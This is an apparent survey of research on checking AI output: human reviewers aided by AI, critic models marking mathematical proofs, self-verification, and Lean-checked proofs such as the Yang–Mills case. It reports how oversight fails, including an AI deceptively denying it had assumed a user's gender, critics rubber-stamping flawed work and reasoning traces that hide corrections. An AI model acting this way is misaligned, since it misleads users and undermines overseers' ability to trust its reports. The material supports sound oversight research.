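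In one case about deception, a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The AI replied "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. It then told the user that it had no information about their gender. All three people who judged the case without help recognised this denial as deceptive. When people saw arguments for and against the denial being truthful, two out of three accepted the argument that it was.

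Dividing a question into smaller ones did not protect people either. On the questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, leaving people little to work out. In another case, Gemini split a comparison of two replies into several questions and gave answers that mostly favoured the same reply, and all three people agreed with it. A series of steps like this can look like careful reasoning even if each step only restates the same preference. The three people took up to six minutes, while people without help took less than a minute and a half.

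### Evidence without a verdict

If people tend to follow a model's conclusion, one remedy is to show them only the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working alone judged 75.1% correctly.

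The experiment on types of help focused on the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was least confident about. It was right on only 60.5% of them, and people did better. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual people when the fact-checker's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
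|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The complete output helped a lot when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Only the selected quotations helped in the first case without doing harm in the second. The confidence score did not solve the problem, even though it was fairly accurate and people knew roughly what it meant.

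The quotations may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. If the search had returned misleading pages, hiding the verdict would have protected people much less. Checking steps against retrieved passages in REVEAL had the same weakness.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to people who had the quotations. This raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for people without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues had much less success dividing the work this way. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and helpers. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. This approach requires a model whose confidence is low when it is wrong,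 which was not reliably true across their eight datasets.

The benefit of the quotations was also temporary. With practice, the same pool of people raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then made no significant difference, and people who saw the complete output did worse than people with no help. Results from a single session with beginners may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant will affect a team that does this work every day.

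### When people search for themselves

In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants looked for evidence themselves, whereas Jain's participants received evidence that a system had already selected. The researchers gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their confidence again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and made a decision.

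Half of the participants also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them test its answer. The list made no significant difference, as participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer instead of spending 20 minutes on each question.

The research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants' notes suggest this happened because several of them found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. But a beginner in a specialised field may miss a contradiction because they don't know what one would look like.

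People did move further towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones, so they were taking account of what they read. But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, and no comparison group researched the same questions without seeing it first. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the misplaced confidence came from GPT-4 and how much from misleading or difficult material online.

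The list of questions was also poor. Specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a beginner to the right answer. The result therefore casts doubt on this list, but is only weak evidence against research guidance in general.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent no messages, perhaps because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

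Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the other 60. They will get about 70 right. A model that is right 75% of the time on both groups will get 75. If the person follows this strategy, answering the 40 themselves and copying the model on the other 60, they will get 40 + 45 = 85, which is more than either would get alone, even though nobody has checked the model's reasoning.

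The shorter conversations don't prove that people did this, because hard questions would also produce long conversations and wrong answers. But the calculation is a good reason to be careful with any result that reports only the accuracy of the pair. Like other outcome evaluations, such a result doesn't show how the answer was reached, in this case by the checker.

### Experts and documents

Most of the people in these experiments were not specialists in what they were judging. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

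The AI's comments seemed to help. The experts' first scores differed from the reference scores by 0.87 points on average, and their revised scores by 0.73. But this comparison leaves out the scores that Dong and colleagues had altered, and nearly all of the remaining AI scores were within a point of the reference. The person who set the reference had also read the AI's comments, so some of the improvement may just be the experts moving towards the AI.

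The altered scores are a better test. Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points and told the experts only that the assistant could be wrong. They excluded eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video, which left 26. For a randomly chosen pair of one error and one correct score, the chance that the experts agreed less with the error was 77%, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts could often tell a bad score from a good one, but not reliably, despite their teaching experience and the warning.

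The experts had watched each video and given their own score before they saw the AI's score, which may have made them harder to sway. Recchia's participants had also stated an opinion first, but most of them had little knowledge to base it on.

The clearest benefit comes from a legal task. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but a reviewer may first have to check that the plaintiff's documents meet a list of requirements. In debt cases, the documents should show that the defendant agreed to the debt and that the plaintiff now owns it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited the documents to support its findings.

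Accuracy on the requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%. These figures imply an increase from about 88% to about 94%, so the help removed nearly half of the errors. Reviewers also spent over 25% less time on each requirement, although the time savings were not statistically significant for agreement to the debt or the chain of ownership.

The share of cases that reviewers correctly rejected rose by 33 percentage points for one category of major error, and the share they correctly accepted rose by 13 points for a category of minor error. Reviewers who had merely become more suspicious, or more trusting, would have improved on one and probably got worse on the other. However, these averages do not separate out the cases in which the assistant was wrong, which the results of Shi and colleagues make especially important to examine.

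### Which help worked

In most of the successful experiments, people looked for faults in a text in front of them while a model pointed to particular places in it. This worked for paid raters reading summaries, contractors reviewing short pieces of code and reviewers checking court documents. A bad suggestion wasted some of their time, but they could usually check the quoted words to see whether the objection was fair. Quotations from web pages helped people new to fact-checking in a similar way.

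Help was much less reliable when the model supplied an answer and an argument for it. People then had to find faults in that answer or argument, often without the knowledge to do so. Extra material from the same model, such as alternative answers, smaller questions, confidence scores or research suggestions, did not consistently make them better at finding faults and sometimes made them worse.

The experiments compared here differed in their tasks, models and participants as well as in the form of help. Jain and colleagues provide the best support for the pattern because they varied only what people saw, but their result covers only single factual sentences and disappeared with practice.

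A checker's knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI as it wrote code, and some tasks contained a defect with no obvious sign. Participants fixed 27.8% of these silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Those who rated their Python skills highly supervised the AI more effectively, but people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing defects than people with less.

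None of these experiments gave a specialist a long chain of thought and a critic to help check it. The results suggest a design worth testing, in which the critic quotes a suspect step, links to the evidence and withholds its verdict on the final answer until the specialist has recorded their own. A fair test would need errors that the critic finds, errors that it misses and objections that are false. It should report the specialist's accuracy on each separately, because the average could be high even if the specialist accepted nearly every error the critic missed.

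## Critic models marking full proofs: Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so the marker has no final answer to compare with a key and must judge the argument itself. This is harder than checking a calculation because each step must be both correct and sufficiently justified.

Suppose a model is asked to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. It might calculate the values for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, get 0, 6, 24 and 60, and conclude that the pattern continues. All four calculations are right and the conclusion is true, but this is not a proof, because the calculations don't rule out an exception at *n* = 1,000. The model could prove it by factoring the expression as (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1). These are three consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, which makes their product divisible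 by 6.

The second argument is also incomplete, because it does not explain why one of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, but few markers would ask for that. In an olympiad proof, it is much less obvious which claims need an argument. A critic that misjudges this will either accept gaps or reject sound work.

### How experts marked Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American university competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models that year, wrote the solutions. The benchmark contains 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total, and 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended problems.

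The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the work. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to mark and another 63 to review.

The annotators marked strictly. They counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own calculation was right. A step that used a theorem had to satisfy the theorem's conditions and apply its conclusion properly. If a step handled a second case "by a similar argument", the annotators had to confirm that the argument carried over.

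By these rules, 58% of the steps were correct. But a single incorrect step makes a proof invalid, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

### Critics that accept almost everything

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 critic models and six PRMs. The table shows how well seven of them judged individual steps and how well they found the first error in a solution, which is the ProcessBench task.

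| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1 on steps | Balanced F1 on finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
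| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

All seven critic models accepted most of the correct steps, but they differed in how many wrong steps they caught. The weakest models accepted nearly every step.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, so its score fell by more than half. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems, solutions from more capable models and stricter rules about justification could all have contributed. The comparison is a little rough, because the PRM's percentages do not fit a set of 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions, which suggests that Pandit and colleagues scored it on only some of them.

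The PRM looked better on whole solutions than on individual steps, because marking one step wrong is enough to reject a solution. It caught only 22% of the wrong steps but rejected 78% of the flawed solutions. It also rejected 44% of the sound ones. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but when asked for the first error, it identified the right step in only 62.7% of them.

In two examples, Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open critic, wrongly accepted a proof step that had a gap. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and treated them as identical. That does not follow, since *x*² and *x* are equal at *x* = 1 but are different polynomials. The critic never mentioned this unfounded generalisation. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out.

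### Fatal and recoverable errors

Not every error ruins a proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, argue that marking only the first error gives too much weight to slips, because models often make a small one before the mistake that matters. Their benchmark for critics contains 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training looked for two kinds of error:

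- A **fatal error** breaks the argument as a whole, for example by proving only one direction of an equivalence.
- A **recoverable error** is a local fault that a small correction would fix, such as a slip in notation or a minor omission.

One proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The model showed that any shortest curve must be a circle and concluded that the circle is the shortest. This is a fatal error in step 9, because the model had not proved that a shortest curve exists. The same logic would make 1 the largest whole number, because any other whole number has a larger square and so cannot be the largest. The proof also mixes up two sign conventions in step 5, a recoverable error.

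The experts recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. For scoring, a proof counts as valid only if it has neither kind of error.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 |
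| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 |

If half of a batch of proofs were valid, about 39% of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be invalid. For GPT-5.5, the figure would be about 25%.

These rates probably make critics look worse than they would on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the easy cases are missing. The scoring rule also penalises a critic that notices a slip and reasonably decides that it doesn't matter. In an analysis of 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, the only fault recorded for 11 was a wrong reference to an earlier step, which can leave the mathematics intact. But 51 contained an unjustified logical leap, which is much harder to excuse.

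GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a routine omission. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 therefore came from this stricter standard.

Models' skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to their overall skill at marking them. On 31 doctoral-level problems that the models both solved and marked, the rank correlation between proof-writing skill and balanced F1 was 0.21. Better writers rejected more invalid proofs (correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49).

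### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic may reject an invalid proof because of an error that isn't there. Kong and colleagues therefore scored the critics a second time, using gpt-oss-120b to compare each critique with the experts' notes:

1. It reads whether the experts judged the proof valid, and whether the critic did. A critic that lists no errors has accepted the proof.
2. It compares each error on the critic's list with the experts' notes. An error matches only if the critic names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support for it in the text of the proof.
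3. It checks whether the critic found the first fatal error and the recoverable errors before it. The critic loses nothing for missing later errors.
4. It looks for false objections.
5. It assigns one of four levels, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.

Applied to the proof about the circle, the rules give these marks:

| What the critic reports | Credit |
|---|---|
| The missing existence proof in step 9 and the sign problem in step 5 | 1 |
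| Only the missing existence proof | 0.75 |
| Only the sign problem | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error in step 3 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 0 |

The grader agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. It did poorly when used as a critic itself, but comparing a critique with an expert's notes is much easier than finding the error.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 under this scoring, at 65.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 76.0 to 64.9. GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs dropped from 73.3 to 55.1, or about 0.75 credits for each invalid proof it rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 0.92, the highest of the 11 critics. It rejected few proofs, perhaps only those with the clearest errors, but its objections were usually right.

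Even the score of 65.1 is inflated, because rejecting an invalid proof for an entirely wrong reason still earns half credit. A critic that rejected every invalid proof for made-up reasons would score 50 on those proofs. This matters little to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but an author trying to repair one would waste time on the wrong step.

### When one rejection is enough

Kong and colleagues also trained their own critic on expert annotations and had it read each proof eight times. A proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had proposed this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* because errors in hard proofs are easy to overlook, but an error that a capable model reports is usually real. Under a majority vote, a flawed proof would pass if only a few readings found the error.

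Suppose that each reading has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof and a 20% chance of noticing the error in a flawed one, independently of the other readings. The rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Sound proofs that pass | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 95% | 20% |
| Eight readings, one rejection is enough | 66% | 83% |
| Eight readings, five rejections needed | Almost 100% | 1% |

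The 66% is 0.95⁸, so a 5% false rejection rate per reading leads to the rejection of about a third of sound proofs over eight readings. The majority vote catches the error less often than a single reading. Huang and colleagues likewise found that majority voting barely changed performance.

However, repeated readings by the same model are not independent. An average false rejection rate of 5% could mean that every sound proof has a 5% chance of rejection at each reading, or that the critic always rejects the same 5 proofs in 100, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar method, and always accepts the other 95. In the second case, 95% of sound proofs would pass all eight readings. Likewise, if a critic always detects the error in 20 out of 100 flawed proofs and never in the other 80, the last seven readings catch no additional flawed proofs.

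The results for the trained critic are much closer to this second pattern. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, the change from one reading to eight had these effects:

| | One reading | Eight readings | Eight readings, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | Almost 100% |

The last column is calculated from the first. The rule lost few valid proofs, but probably for the same reason that its gain was disappointing, which is that the readings mostly repeated each other's verdicts. The set is small, so a change of two points is only about one proof.

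Huang and colleagues got more from extra readings by changing what the critic examines each time. The critic first reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%.

Some of that fall may not be real. Huang and colleagues read samples of the rejected proofs that human markers had passed, and sorted the critics' objections:

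| Critic | Serious error that the markers had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small, and the judges had an interest in showing that their method worked. Still, when a strong critic rejects a proof that the experts accepted, the proof is worth rechecking before assuming the critic is wrong. On AdvancedMathBench, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections were too strict. The difference may reflect how carefully the experts labelled the proofs or what the two groups considered a serious error.

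### Finding an error and confirming it

Another way to limit false rejections is to have the critic confirm each objection before acting on it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, a model searches the whole proof and then smaller pieces of it, listing everything that might be wrong. The system then checks each suspected error separately, 16 times, to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. It rejects the proof if the share of checks confirming any one error passes a threshold.

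Nie and colleagues compared this with 16 ordinary readings of the whole proof, setting the threshold for each method so that it would reject no more than 5% of sound proofs. They used older models to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the critic.

| Flawed proofs rejected by gpt-oss-120b | 16 readings | Separate search and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
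| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% |

If 50 out of 1,000 research-level proofs were sound, an expert who read every proof that passed would find about 47 of the sound ones with either method. The expert would also have to read about 609 flawed proofs with the first method and 399 with the second. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs on which they reported the results. A user would have to set the threshold on other proofs, and it might work less well on new ones.

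### What smaller critics can do

Repeated readings take less compute if a small model can do them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

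When Naik and colleagues asked for three verdicts on the same proof, the small models were up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict each time. They also accepted more of the flawed proofs, often because they repeated the faulty reasoning or because they supplied a missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

One of the instructions that Naik and colleagues tried makes use of the second habit by telling the critic to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any real repairs. It was one of 12 instructions, each for a different kind of check. Together they led gpt-oss-120b to find 137 of 140 known errors. No single instruction came close to that, and the strictest caught only 108. The total overstates how well the method works, because an automated search had refined the instructions on these same proofs. Some of the instructions also made the model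 reject more than a third of the sound proofs.

The final system therefore reads each proof 12 times, using eight different instructions, and passes it if at least eight readings accept it. On one of the three collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's average from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. In several cases the small models matched the large ones.

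Twelve readings with the same instruction did not work as well, because their mistakes were too similar. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same result as an ordinary prompt. The improvement came from having separate readings look for different things, as it did when Huang and colleagues divided up the proof.

Strict instructions can also make a strong critic worse. A prompt requiring a step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's average by 27.3% because the model rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a critic working line by line can miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

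### Marking its own work

A model that checks its own proof may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to fix their own reasoning without outside feedback. Hard2Verify is a more recent test of self-checking, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked its own solutions and those of the other two.

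GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. This could be due to favouritism, or Gemini's errors may have been more subtle, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions.

A second model is not always a better checker than the model that wrote the solution. Claude Sonnet 4 missed most of the errors in the solutions by the two stronger models, so GPT-5 would have been a better checker of its own solutions than Claude was.

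Pandit and colleagues also found that models were usually better at marking their own steps than at writing correct ones. A model that approved every step it wrote would get the same score on both, so this result is less encouraging than it seems.

Training a model to critique solutions may help less when the solutions are its own. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B tended to "rubber-stamp" flawed solutions. The researchers had the model write critiques while it could see a correct solution, then trained it on those critiques with the correct solution removed. When the model critiqued and corrected solutions known to be wrong, training raised the share that ended up right from 39.7% to 50.0%. For its own solutions, the share rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. Many of these were already right, which left less room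 for improvement, but a separate model, o1-mini, reached 65.8% on the same solutions.

A model's written reasoning may not show every error it detects. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of small open models. On school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right answer after a trace that still contained the error. In one example, the trace concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its trace much more often, on 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder problems.

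A silent correction may rescue a numerical answer, but it cannot rescue a proof, where the written steps are the answer.

A reviewer model may make the same mistakes as the solver, even when the two are different models. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers, and a language model reviewed them. According to the paper, the solver and reviewer may share mathematical errors, and the number of proposals that passed review is not the number of problems solved.

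### Newer critics

Models have become much better at writing proofs since these tests. By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which requires proofs that a computer can check. They may not have improved as much at marking proofs, since the two skills were only weakly related in AdvancedMathBench.

Direct evidence about newer critics comes from small samples. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from machine learning papers withdrawn from a conference. It told the model that every published proof has some defect, and asked it to rate how serious the defects were from 0 to 10. The model gave a score of at least 5 to 12 of the 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and to 2 of the 13 that reviewers had called correct. Treating 5 as the threshold for rejection gives a balanced F1 of about 77, close to GPT-5.5's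 76.0 on AdvancedMathBench. But with only 30 proofs, the true figure could easily be much higher or lower, and the reviewers may have missed flaws in the proofs they called correct.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in computer science, accepts a proof if two out of three readings by GPT-5.5 pass it. One of the benchmark's authors checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but if a quarter of accepted proofs were flawed, a sample of ten would still contain no flawed ones about 6% of the time. The check also doesn't measure how many sound proofs the readings rejected.

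Nie and colleagues applied their method to research papers using newer commercial models. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined, and human experts confirmed them. The main results still held after the mistakes were corrected. Nie and colleagues do not report how many false objections the experts had to dismiss, so it is unclear how much work it took to find these mistakes.

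The method also found a mistake in an earlier draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed the mistake.

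## Proofs checked by computer and the experts who still read them

People and critic models can both overlook a gap in a proof written in ordinary language. A formal proof removes most of that risk. Its author writes the statement and the argument in a programming language with exact rules, and a small program called a kernel checks every inference against those rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

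Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Taylor values it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of Lean-checked mathematics that new proofs can build on.

### A proof that passes and a definition that is wrong

Suppose someone wants a formal proof that the square of an odd number is odd. In words, it would contain three things:

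1. **Definition:** A whole number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*.
2. **Statement:** If *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. **Argument:** Take the *k* that belongs to *n*. Then *n* × *n* = (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so 2*k*² + 2*k* is the whole number that the definition requires.

The kernel confirms that the algebra is right and that the result has the form given in the definition.

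Suppose the author forgets the "+ 1" in the definition, so that "odd" means *n* = 2*k*, the usual definition of even. The statement still reads "if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd", and the author can still prove it, because 2*k* × 2*k* = 2(2*k*²). Lean would accept this proof, and every inference in it would be valid, but the theorem would be about even numbers.

Slips that make a statement false do less harm than those that leave it true but change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version carelessly stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any attempt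 to prove it.

Xena also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. Even when Lean works correctly, a definition can mislead readers about what has been proved. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians who have a model write their Lean code to learn to read the statements themselves.

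### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Yang–Mills theory underlies the modern physics of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the pure theory, which has force carriers but no matter, exists in four dimensions. Proving existence is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, also requires a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

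Before publication, OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe. In their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they describe checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the written proof. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

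The statement of 25 November relies on the computer to check that the formal proof is valid. Douglas and colleagues considered the hard question to be "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

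A toy example shows how this can happen. Someone announces that they have constructed a prime number above 100, but they formally prove only that it is odd and above 100. The proof is valid, but 105 would also satisfy the theorem, and it is not prime. If the number they constructed is 101, the announcement is still true, and they can show this by proving a stronger theorem about the same number. Similarly, the committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

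The construction was sound, but the first theorem did not establish that, so anyone who relied on the original check would have been right partly by luck.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof compiles whether or not its author names the people whose ideas it uses. Experts had made the same complaint about an earlier batch of ten results and accused OpenAI of research misconduct, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

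The committee's conduct was also controversial, because it withheld the material while it worked, which prevented other experts from looking for problems. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the proof can then appear with an explanation of what it establishes. But they accept that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of.

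### Mistakes that experts had published

The classification of finite simple groups is a good counterexample to the idea, which a reader might take from Yang–Mills, that computers check the logic and experts catch the real problems. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

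*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. It also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy.

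The most substantial error was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key result in the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem by a different route. Specialists had relied on the published proof for years without noticing that one of its arguments failed.

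Formal checking also greatly reduces how much people have to read. Someone who read one line of Axiom's code every second, eight hours a day, would need about 1,500 days to finish it. To understand what the code proves, they need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which come to around 5,600 lines according to Xena.

In mid-November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, those of the 26 "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof. This reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally included every finite simple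 group, the theorem would be true but worthless, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

### When the checked proof is not the written one

Even when the Lean code proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the accompanying paper, which is what most mathematicians read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, looked for such mismatches by asking GPT-6 Astra to put short written proofs into Lean and by comparing one of OpenAI's papers with its published code. The OpenAI paper proves that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time.

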